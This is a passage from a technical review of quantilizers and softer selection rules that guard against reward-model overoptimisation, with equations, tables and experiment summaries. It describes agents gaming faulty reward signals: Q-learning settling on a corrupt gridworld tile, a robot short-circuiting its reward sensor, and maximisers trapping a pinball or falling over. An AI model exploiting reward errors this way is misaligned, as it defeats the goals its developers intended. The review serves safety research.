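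where $\hat{r}$ is the proxy score, β sets the degree of caution, and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.005, then λ is 0.9. The rule discards the lower 90% of responses, as a 0.1-quantilizer does, but its density ratio climbs from 0 at the cut-off to 20 at the top, where the quantilizer's is 10 throughout.

This rule maximises the expected proxy score minus a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average squared density ratio. Squaring suits this measure of accuracy because, by a standard inequality, the average size of the proxy's error under any policy is at most

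$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]\;\varepsilon^2}$$

The same inequality applies to quantilizers. The average squared density ratio of a q-quantilizer is 1/q, so with q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the proxy's average error is at most 0.032. The KL penalty common in reinforcement learning has no comparable guarantee. Huang and colleagues point out that the density ratios of a policy trained with it can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, and that in some cases no setting of the penalty gives the best achievable guarantee.

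To apply the chi-squared rule, a developer draws N responses and uses them to estimate λ. The developer then goes through the responses in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio, and returns the first one accepted. Increasing N brings the result closer to the intended distribution. It doesn't strengthen selection for the proxy score, which β controls separately, whereas drawing more responses in best-of-n does.

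The researchers tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school mathematics problems. The true score is whether the final answer is correct, so the experiment did not need a gold model. They generated 20,000 responses to each problem and resampled from them. With a small language model called Phi-3-Mini as the base policy, accuracy changed as follows, with uncertainties of about one percentage point either way:

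| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared rule, best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 made the answers worse than no selection. The chi-squared rule avoided this damage, though its gain was too small to distinguish from zero. With the two strongest reward models, the two methods did not clearly differ.

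The comparison favours the chi-squared rule because the researchers chose the best β but kept n at 8,192. Accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, so a smaller n would have done better. Their theory also predicts little difference between the two methods when answers are either right or wrong, since well-tuned best-of-n is then close to optimal. The results are good evidence that the chi-squared rule is safer when a developer draws too many samples, but they don't show that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

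### A quantilizer derived from pairwise errors

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that mean squared error is the wrong measure for a reward model trained on comparisons. Multiplying every proxy score by ten changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n selects. People also rarely observe a true numerical reward, only which of two responses someone prefers. Sriraman and Block therefore use the proxy's pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the probability that it misorders two random responses from the base policy. If the proxy or the true reward ties the two responses but the other does not, that counts as half an error. They measure success by the true win rate against the base policy.

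By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It still gets worse when n is too large, so they looked for a rule that does not. They started from the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{r}(y)] - R_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w(y) - M)_+\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible proxy score and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty applies only to the part of a density ratio above M. According to their Lemma 1, the best policy samples from the base policy's responses in the top 1/M by proxy score. This is exactly a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

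The penalty is just large enough to act as a cap. Pushing a density ratio above M incurs a penalty of $R_{\max}$ for each unit of probability moved, and moving that probability to a better response raises the proxy score by at most $R_{\max}$. The optimal policy therefore never needs to exceed M, and the problem reduces to the one Taylor solved, which is to maximise the proxy score with a cap on every density ratio. (With a smaller penalty, the solution can be more complicated.) Sriraman and Block seem to have reached the rule independently. They present it as a variant of best-of-n and do not cite Taylor.

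In practice, a quantilizer takes N draws and picks at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it picks from the best 100. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in 2024, calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. For a language model with a reward model, the procedure needs only a few more lines of code than best-of-n, although drawing 1,000 responses takes a lot of compute.

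The finite version satisfies the density cap exactly. If the rule picks from the top k of N draws, each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so no response becomes more than N/k times as likely as before, and N/k is at most M. Taylor's cost bound therefore holds for any number of draws.

Theorem 5 in the paper bounds how far the rule's true win rate can fall below that of any comparison policy. Writing w* for the comparison policy's density ratio, the shortfall is at most

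$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w^*(y) - M)_+\big] + M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

up to a constant factor. The first term covers whatever the comparison policy achieves with density ratios above M, which the rule cannot match. The second is the effect of the proxy's mistakes and the third is sampling error. Suppose the comparison policy makes the truly best tenth of responses ten times as likely, M is 10, N is 1,000 and the pairwise error is 1%. The three terms are 0, 0.10 and 0.001. Drawing more samples can only reduce the last one. In the corresponding bound for best-of-n, the number of draws multiplies the pairwise error.

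The proof contains a simpler guarantee with no unstated constants. A q-quantilizer's win rate as scored by the proxy is $1 - q/2$, and its true win rate can differ from this by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}/q$, so

$$\text{true win rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}{q}$$

This bound has the same form as the earlier bound on true value, with the pairwise error replacing the hidden cost, because both follow from the same cap on the density ratio.

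An example shows how the two rules respond to extra samples. Suppose the proxy puts the very worst 0.5% of responses at the top of its ranking and orders all the others correctly, which gives a pairwise error of about 1%. The next table shows the true win rate in this example, and the lowest win rate that the density cap guarantees for any proxy with the same pairwise error:

| Draws | Best-of-n, guaranteed | Best-of-n, in the example | Top tenth, guaranteed | Top tenth, in the example |
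|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| 100 | None | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| 1,000 | None | 1% | 85% | 90% |
| 10,000 | None | 0.3% | 85% | 90% |

With ten draws the rules are identical, since the top tenth is a single response. With 1,000 draws, best-of-n almost always returns a bad response. The other rule still returns one about 5% of the time.

But real reward models have pairwise errors far above 1%. At the best choice of q, the guaranteed win rate is $1 - \sqrt{2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}$, which is above 50% only if the pairwise error is below 12.5%. The proxies in Wang and colleagues' experiments chose the wrong response in about 20% of held-out comparisons. If their error on pairs from the base policy was similar, this bound does not guarantee that any quantilizer would beat the base policy. A real proxy's mistakes may mostly be between responses of similar quality, in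 which case a quantilizer would do much better than the bound, but this would have to be measured.

The guarantee is also weaker against an opponent other than the base policy, such as a stronger language model. If the opponent makes some responses up to L times as likely as the base policy does, the terms for the proxy's mistakes and for the comparison policy's excess grow by a factor of L, and the sampling term becomes $\sqrt{M/N}$. With M = 10, reducing that term to 0.01 takes 100,000 draws instead of 100.

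Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared rule can do much worse than the quantilizer on win rate. Their proof uses a proxy that gives a few bad responses a very large lead, as in this example:

| Response | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the good and bad responses in their original proportions, so it returns a bad one 1% of the time and has a true win rate of 94%. The chi-squared rule gives more weight to higher scores, and a bad response scores ten times as high as a good one. At its best setting, the rule returns a bad response 9% of the time and has a win rate of 86%. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so the size of an error does not affect it. This protects it here, but also prevents it from benefiting when a much higher proxy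 score does reflect better quality.

Sriraman and Block do not expect their rule to replace best-of-n. The rule still needs a well-chosen M, and a developer who can tune n gets a similar guarantee from best-of-n. They recommend their rule where developers want to add samples without risking a decline.

### Why win rate hides disasters

A win rate counts a catastrophic response as one loss, the same as a response slightly worse than its rival. Suppose most responses have true values within a point or two of each other, but a selection rule starts to produce one response in 1,000 with a true value of −1,000. The average true value falls by about 1, which could cancel the entire gain from selection, while the win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

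This difference accounts for the disagreement over best-of-n. Huang and colleagues proved it suboptimal with examples in which rare responses have a large effect on the average true reward. Sriraman and Block explain that such examples barely affect the win rate, so best-of-n can be optimal by that measure. They also prove that a small pairwise error does not imply any general limit on the loss of true reward. Their results therefore support using quantilizers to get better ordinary responses, but the case for using them to protect against disasters still depends on Taylor's bound and on how rarely the base policy causes a disaster.

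A single value of q gives both guarantees. With a pairwise error of 1%, picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 draws wins at least 85% of comparisons and makes any disaster at most ten times as likely. Best-of-10 has the same limit on disasters and wins at least 81% of comparisons, with a hundredth of the samples.

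## Experiments with softer and more cautious selection rules

Sriraman and Block designed their top-fraction rule so that extra samples would do no harm. Other researchers pursued the same aim by choosing less greedily among the samples, using gold scores to decide how strongly to select, or correcting the proxy score before selecting. They tested these rules against gold reward models or on questions with known answers. The results are indirect evidence about quantilizers, and their relevance depends on how closely each rule resembles one.

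### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and returns one of them at random, favouring those with high proxy scores. If the proxy scores are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, it returns response i with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Suppose four responses have proxy scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With λ = 5, their chances of being selected are 2%, 8%, 34% and 56%. At λ = 0 all four are equally likely, which is equivalent to sampling from the base policy, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed while n grows, the rule approaches exponential tilting, so drawing more samples eventually stops strengthening the selection.

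A developer has to set both n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with a single setting, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. The density at proxy rank u is

$$(1 + \mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

which is almost the same as exponential tilting by rank. When the two rules have the same average proxy rank, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats.

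Khalaf and colleagues first tested the rules on a proxy with an error they had built in. A language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers treated a reward model's scores as the true ones. The proxy agreed with those scores except among the best responses, whose order it reversed. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

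A gold-versus-proxy experiment followed, using proxies with 44 million parameters trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ kept the gold score at its peak as n increased. In runs where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was 0, which means no selection. Choosing λ this well requires knowing the gold score, so the experiment measures what good tuning can achieve, and a developer who guesses λ may do worse.

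Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, compared soft and ordinary best-of-n using a strong and a weak proxy. A 1-billion-parameter language model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, with n up to 256, and another language model scored the answers for harmlessness. With the weak proxy, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening the rule reduced the decline. Replacing the weak proxy with the strong one mattered much more, since scores with the weak proxy all lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, while those with the strong proxy ranged up to about 0.85.

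Aminian and colleagues also bound how far each rule can fall short of the best possible policy. Lowering λ reduces the influence of the proxy's largest errors but increases a term proportional to 1/λ, because a soft rule often doesn't select the best candidate. The bound also grows as the base policy becomes less likely to write the best response. That probability is tiny for long answers, so the bound explains the trade-off but can't predict the size of the shortfall.

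### How many times the gold score can turn

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the expected gold score either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This would make tuning easy, because a developer who found a turning point would know that there was no other.

The theorem covers best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson but not quantilizers, which fail two of its conditions. The first is that every setting of the rule gives some probability to the same responses, whereas tightening a quantilizer's q from 0.2 to 0.1 removes ranks 0.8 to 0.9 altogether. The second is that stronger selection always favours a higher rank over a lower one, whereas the same change in q doubles the density equally at every rank above 0.9. The exclusion is justified, because in the earlier example with a band of bad responses at ranks 0.85 to 0.86, the quantilizer's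 gold score rises, falls and rises again.

In fact the theorem is also false for best-of-n as stated. Suppose that responses with proxy ranks between 0.6 and 0.8 have a gold score of 1, as do those in the top 0.1%, and that all others score 0. The expected gold score is then

$$0.8^n - 0.6^n + 1 - 0.999^n$$

It rises from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.30 at n = 3, falls to 0.03 at n = 25, and climbs to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof wrongly applies Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, which is about a fixed function, to a function that changes with n.

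The theorem holds with the extra condition that g(u), the average gold score at proxy rank u, rises to a single peak and then falls. For any constant c, g(u) − c then changes sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back. Karlin's theorem implies the same for best-of-n's expected gold score minus c, so the expected score cannot have two separate peaks.

Under this condition, the result also holds for quantilizers. Lowering q stops raising the average gold score once responses at the cut-off have a higher gold score than the average of those kept. If g has a single peak, this remains true for every smaller q, so the average gold score has at most one peak as q falls.

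Whether real proxies satisfy the condition has to be tested by experiment. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the average gold scores had a single peak, but the gold scores of the responses chosen for their riddle rose, fell and rose again. Assuming a single peak therefore seems reasonable for averages over many prompts but risky for any particular prompt.

### Tuning the strength with gold scores

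HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the turning point. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and finds the setting at which the gold score stops changing. For best-of-n, it differentiates the density $n u^{n-1}$ with respect to n and solves

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The solution is usually not a whole number, so HedgeTune rounds it. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that the covariance between proxy rank and gold score averages zero when candidates are weighted by their chance of selection. A positive covariance means stronger selection would still help. The researchers report numerical problems when tuning soft best-of-n this way, and their theorem does not cover that rule.

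The simplest HedgeTune example uses a gold score proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that its maximum is 1. Best-of-n scores 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.27 at n = 100, and HedgeTune correctly returns 12. A quantilizer with q = 0.135 would score 0.80 on the same gold curve. Its maximum density ratio is also lower, at 7.4 compared with 12 for best-of-12.

HedgeTune only chooses how strongly another rule selects, without limiting the density ratio or changing the proxy score. A developer could use the same data to choose q. HedgeTune needs gold labels, which in practice would have to come from people, an expensive judge or questions with known answers. It also has the same weakness as the theorem. In the example with two good regions, an algorithm that searches for a zero slope could stop at n = 3 or at the low point near n = 25, and would miss the much higher scores at large n.

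### Combining several models

An older approach corrects the proxy score by using several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

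Suppose the five proxies all give one response a score of 2, and give another scores of 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The second response has the higher average, 2.4, even though three of the five proxies score it lower. Its lowest score is 1 and its average minus half the variance is 0.48, while the first response gets 2 on both measures, so both cautious methods choose the first.

With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the gold score did not decline under either cautious method, even with the 25% label noise that made it decline under the plain average. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for single proxies, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Most of the benefit came from the first four proxies.

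In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimisation on their own but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered the gold score considerably. Disagreement among the proxies helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their plain average, but only by about 20% when the objective penalised variance.

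An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Proxies that share training data and a pretrained model may well overrate the same responses. A gold-model experiment with one family of small proxies may understate this problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A newer method learns how much to trust each model. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, call it a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. One language model writes n candidate answers, and several models score each of them. SLOP adds up the scores with weights $\omega_i$ and subtracts the score $s_1$ of the model that wrote the answers, because sampling from that model has already favoured the answers it considers likely:

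$$\sum_i \omega_i s_i(x,y) - s_1(x,y)$$

The algorithm then returns the candidate with the highest total, or picks one at random as soft best-of-n does. It learns the weights by gradient ascent on 200 questions with known answers.

On GSM8K, the researchers pooled four small language models and used the average log-probability each gave to an answer's tokens as its score. They tested the method on 1,119 other questions. The next table averages the percentage of correct answers over values of n from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column uses whichever single model, or unweighted sum of models, gave the best results:

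| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best-of-n | SLOP, highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The gains over best-of-n are small and disappear when the strongest model writes the answers. Once the score was well calibrated, softening the choice only reduced accuracy. Picking at random was less accurate than taking the highest total in all four cases, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

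SLOP can also give a model a negative weight. One test used multiple-choice science questions and artificial proxies with different error rates. The learned weight became negative when a proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, because its choice then helped identify a wrong answer. HedgeTune could only reduce the weight to zero. A quantilizer could not use this information either, unless someone first reversed the proxy's ranking.

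### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A single reward model can also be used to detect its own likely errors. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) work from the premise that proxies fail on responses unlike those they were trained on. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of each response. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unusual. Their selection rule, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the proxy score and returns the response with the highest result. The method requires access to the reward model's internal representations, but no gold labels.

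The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and scored them with OASST, the weakest reward model in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the predictor on GSM8K problems only, then also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks:

| Benchmark | Proxy, best n | Proxy, n = 512 | Caution, best n | Caution, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
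|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution beat best-of-n even when best-of-n used its best n, whereas the chi-squared rule generally did not. Caution did not remove overoptimisation, though. Accuracy fell from its peak by 1.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard, although Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with n.

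Part of the gain may come from detecting missing formatting. The last column shows that, on the two unfamiliar benchmarks, choosing the most typical response worked better than combining typicality with the proxy score. In one example, a wrong answer that the proxy ranked first out of 1,000 fell to 996th under the cautious rule. The researchers think it fell because it lacked the required answer format. A penalty that detects missing formatting would raise accuracy on these benchmarks but might not help with open-ended requests.

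Accuracy also depended on the predictor's training target and size. When the predictor was trained to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%. Larger predictors that matched the representation more closely did slightly worse than small ones, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

### Quantile rewards without a cut-off

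In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) replace each response's proxy score with its proxy rank, which they call the quantile reward. Despite its name, QRPO then trains a policy towards exponential tilting by rank, not towards a quantilizer. The target density at rank u is proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

QRPO uses ranks because the density must be divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and this constant is usually too hard to estimate with raw proxy scores. Ranks are evenly spread from 0 to 1 whatever the proxy, so the constant has an exact formula. QRPO can then train on individual responses by ordinary regression, adjusting the policy until the logarithm of each density ratio matches its target.

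This target has no cut-off. At β = 0.1, its highest density ratio is 10, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer, but only 63% of its responses come from the top tenth. Matrenok and colleagues liken the target to best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here.

QRPO could be adapted to train something close to a quantilizer, because it also allows transformed ranks as rewards. If responses in the top tenth had a reward of 1 and all others 0, then at β = 0.1 the target policy would give the top tenth a density ratio of 9.996 and the rest a total probability of 0.04%. The trained policy would only approximate this target, and the regression would not enforce the cap on the density ratio for responses absent from the training data. The developer would also need a good estimate of each response's rank. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, and with only one, every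 estimated rank is 0 or 1.

The published experiments used the same reward model for training and for test scores, so they do not test overoptimisation against a separate gold model. Another judge compared the final policies' answers with a baseline model's, but a single comparison at the end of training cannot show whether quality had peaked earlier.

### How the rules compare with a quantilizer

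These rules differ in how much they can multiply the probability of a rare response. Any rule that draws n responses and returns one has at least the same limit as best-of-n, a maximum density ratio of n. Some of the rules have a tighter one:

| Rule | What it changes | Maximum density ratio | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The choice among responses | 1/q | A value for q |
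| Soft best-of-n | The choice among responses | n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ)), for scores from 0 to 1 | A value for λ |
| Best-of-Poisson | The number of samples | μ + 1 | A value for μ |
| HedgeTune | The strength only | That of the rule it tunes | Gold scores for a sample |
| Cautious ensemble | The score | n | Several reward models |
| Caution | The score | n | The reward model's internal representations |
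| SLOP | The score and the strength | n | Answers to about 200 questions |
| QRPO's target | The policy's weights | About 1/β | Estimated proxy ranks |

Best-of-n caps the density ratio at n, which is a very loose limit in these experiments. If the base policy produces a disaster once in a million responses and every proxy in the ensemble overrates it, best-of-12,500 could produce one 1.25% of the time, compared with at most 0.001% for a 0.1-quantilizer. But if the ensemble ranks the disaster correctly, best-of-12,500 will almost never select it. Correcting the score and capping the density ratio address different risks, and a developer can do both by running a quantilizer on the corrected score.

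Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson do cap the ratio, but they make less use of the cap than a quantilizer does. The next table sets the maximum ratio to 10 for each rule. The gold scores come from the earlier worked example, in which the proxy is right except about the top 1%:

| Rule | Average proxy rank | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 0.751 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 0.718 |
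| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 0.901 | 0.711 |
| Exponential tilting by rank, λ = 10 | 0.900 | 0.710 |

The last three are nearly interchangeable. The softer rules let a developer set the strength of selection precisely, and soft best-of-n can also use more samples without selecting much more strongly. At equal strength, the softer rules behave much like best-of-n, so their success in experiments supports stopping at the right strength but only weakly supports a quantilizer's sharp cut-off.

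### Picking at random from the top responses

None of the gold-model experiments described so far picks at random from the top fraction by proxy score, and there may be no published experiment that does. An appendix to *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) comes close, using mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers ranked 50 answers to each problem with one of two 7-billion-parameter reward models, and recorded the proportion of correct answers among the top 1, 5, 10 and 25. They wanted to compare the reward models and did not mention quantilizers, but the proportion correct among the top 5 equals the expected accuracy of picking one of those five at random, which is the finite version of a 0.1-quantilizer.

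| Pick at random from | Maximum density ratio | Weaker model, GSM8K | Weaker model, MATH | Stronger model, GSM8K | Stronger model, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 (best-of-50) | 50 | 80.8% | 43.8% | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| Top 5 | 10 | 81.9% | 45.8% | 84.5% | 51.1% |
| Top 10 | 5 | 82.1% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 50.3% |
| Top 25 | 2 | 81.1% | 46.1% | 81.8% | 47.0% |

With the weaker reward model, picking from the top ten beat best-of-50 by 1.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH, while reducing the maximum density ratio from 50 to 5. With the stronger one, best-of-50 was the most accurate, but picking from the top five was only 0.1 points worse on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. One would expect this pattern if the weaker model's errors are concentrated near the top of its ranking.

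The differences are small and are reported without margins of error. The comparison also omits best-of-n at smaller n, which might have done nearly as well as picking from the top ten. Every wrong answer to a mathematics problem counts the same, so the experiment does not test protection against rare disasters.

For questions with a single correct answer, taking a majority vote among the top responses works better than choosing one at random. With the weaker reward model, a vote among the top 25 was right 85.8% of the time on GSM8K and 56.5% on MATH, well above any of the methods that picked a single response.

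## Experiments that ran a quantilizer directly

Researchers built quantilizers and measured their true reward in 2017 and again in 2019. Both experiments used small simulated tasks instead of language models. The researchers wrote the true reward and the faulty one themselves, so they did not need a gold model.

### A gridworld with one corrupt tile

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some places. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their experiment used a grid of 25 tiles, on which an agent can move one tile at a time or stay put. The grid has one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9 per step, and one corrupt tile, which shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. Empty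 tiles are worth 0.1. The agent sees only the observed reward, not the true reward.

The quantilising agent moves at random until it has visited every tile. It then lists the tiles whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays. The threshold determines the fraction q of options the agent keeps, whereas Taylor's rule sets q directly. With four goal tiles, five of the 25 tiles meet the threshold, so the agent is in effect a 0.2-quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over tiles.

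Everitt and colleagues compared it with two ordinary reinforcement learning agents. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each move and takes the best one, except for a random move 10% of the time. Softmax Q-learning always picks its moves at random but favours those with high estimates. These are the average rewards with four goal tiles, over 100 runs of a million steps each:

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
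|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent found the corrupt tile and spent almost all its time there. The quantilising agent received nearly the same observed reward but more than 70 times as much true reward.

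Random choice helps because the corrupt tile is the one a maximiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues compare this to shuffling the input to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most inputs but very slow on a few. With shuffling, no particular input is reliably slow. If corruption affected tiles at random, regardless of the agent's preference, randomising would not help.

They also prove a guarantee. If K states clear the threshold and at most m of them are corrupt, the expected true reward per step is at least

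$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{K}\right)$$

because each of the other states is worth at least δ. Raising the threshold increases the first factor but may leave fewer states to choose from, which makes the corrupt ones a larger share.

An agent's behaviour depends on what it randomises over. Softmax picks among moves, and many moves can lead to the same corrupt state. In an example with two states, one move leads to the honest state and all the others to the corrupt one. With enough moves, a softmax agent spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while the quantilising agent settles in either state with equal probability. Picking at random among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way as softmax, since many policies may collect their reward from one corrupt state. A language model can likewise express one exploit in many wordings, and a quantilizer's chance of returning the exploit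 depends on the combined probability of those wordings under the base policy.

### Variation between runs

The quantilising agent chooses once per run, so its true reward is near either 0.9 or 0. With four goal tiles, it should choose the corrupt tile in a fifth of runs, which gives an average true reward of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The measured standard deviations were between 0.32 and 0.39. An agent that chose again at regular intervals would have the same expected reward and much less variation between runs. But it would have an 89% chance of choosing the corrupt tile at least once in ten choices, which is worse if a single visit does lasting harm.

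The three thresholds ought to give the same results, since all of them exclude the empty tiles and admit every goal tile. The next table compares the measured true rewards with the average that an even choice would produce:

| Goal tiles | Even choice | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

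With two or four goal tiles, the differences are about as large as chance would produce over 100 runs, but with one goal tile they are far larger. At δ = 0.8, the agent's reward was what it would get by settling on the goal in about one run in 20, when it should have done so in half of them. The guarantee for this case is 0.8 × (1 − 1/2), or 0.40, which is eight times the measured reward. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, and an implementation error seems much more likely than bad luck. In the shorter conference version, they present only the results for four goal tiles and say, correctly for those results, that different thresholds perform similarly.

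### Selecting among human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. The method ranks the recorded episodes by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and trains a neural network to predict the player's action in each situation. This kind of training is called behavioural cloning, and with q = 1 it is plain imitation. Carey altered three standard environments so that maximising the proxy would lead to bad behaviour:

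| Task | Episodes | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step taken to reach the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Distance travelled plus length of the episode | Leaned forward and fell over |
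| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser on all three tasks. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper was also substantially better than the imitator, a result based on five training runs. Larger values of q in Hopper brought little improvement over the imitator, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

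Carey states in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, and Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, described it as beating both imitation and reinforcement learning in every environment. The results in Carey's paper contradict Krakovna's description.

Comparing the quantilizer with imitation is more informative than comparing it with the maximisers, because the maximisers were reinforcement learning agents that explored for themselves and could find tricks that people playing normally would seldom use. Copying people avoids most such tricks even without any selection. Isolating the effect of the cut-off would require a maximiser confined to the same demonstrations, just as best-of-n is confined to the base policy's responses, but Carey did not include one.

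The quantilizer succeeded in Hopper because the human recordings with more forward lean also tended to have higher true reward. In Mountain Car, a smaller q raised the proxy reward without improving on imitation. In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not reliably raise even the game score, so the selection itself had failed and the result is weak evidence about the fault in the reward. The selection may have failed for lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 episodes is about four episodes.

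In theory, Video Pinball was the best case for quantilizing. It is the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden part of the reward is never positive, so Taylor's guarantee covers only that task.

The trained networks also only approximate a quantilizer. In Hopper, the controller used the average predicted movement at each joint instead of sampling an action from the network's predictions. If players pushed a joint forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the controller would not push it at all, which no player chose to do. The 1/q limit on the density ratio does not hold for this controller, so the paper's best result is evidence for copying the top 1% of demonstrations but not for the quantilizer's protection against rare harm.

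Carey also mentions related work from 2017, in which Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization as a way to plan with a learned model of the environment. Their proxy was the model's estimate of how well a plan would do, so its errors came from training, like a reward model's. Mishra and colleagues did not analyse in much detail why the method worked.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

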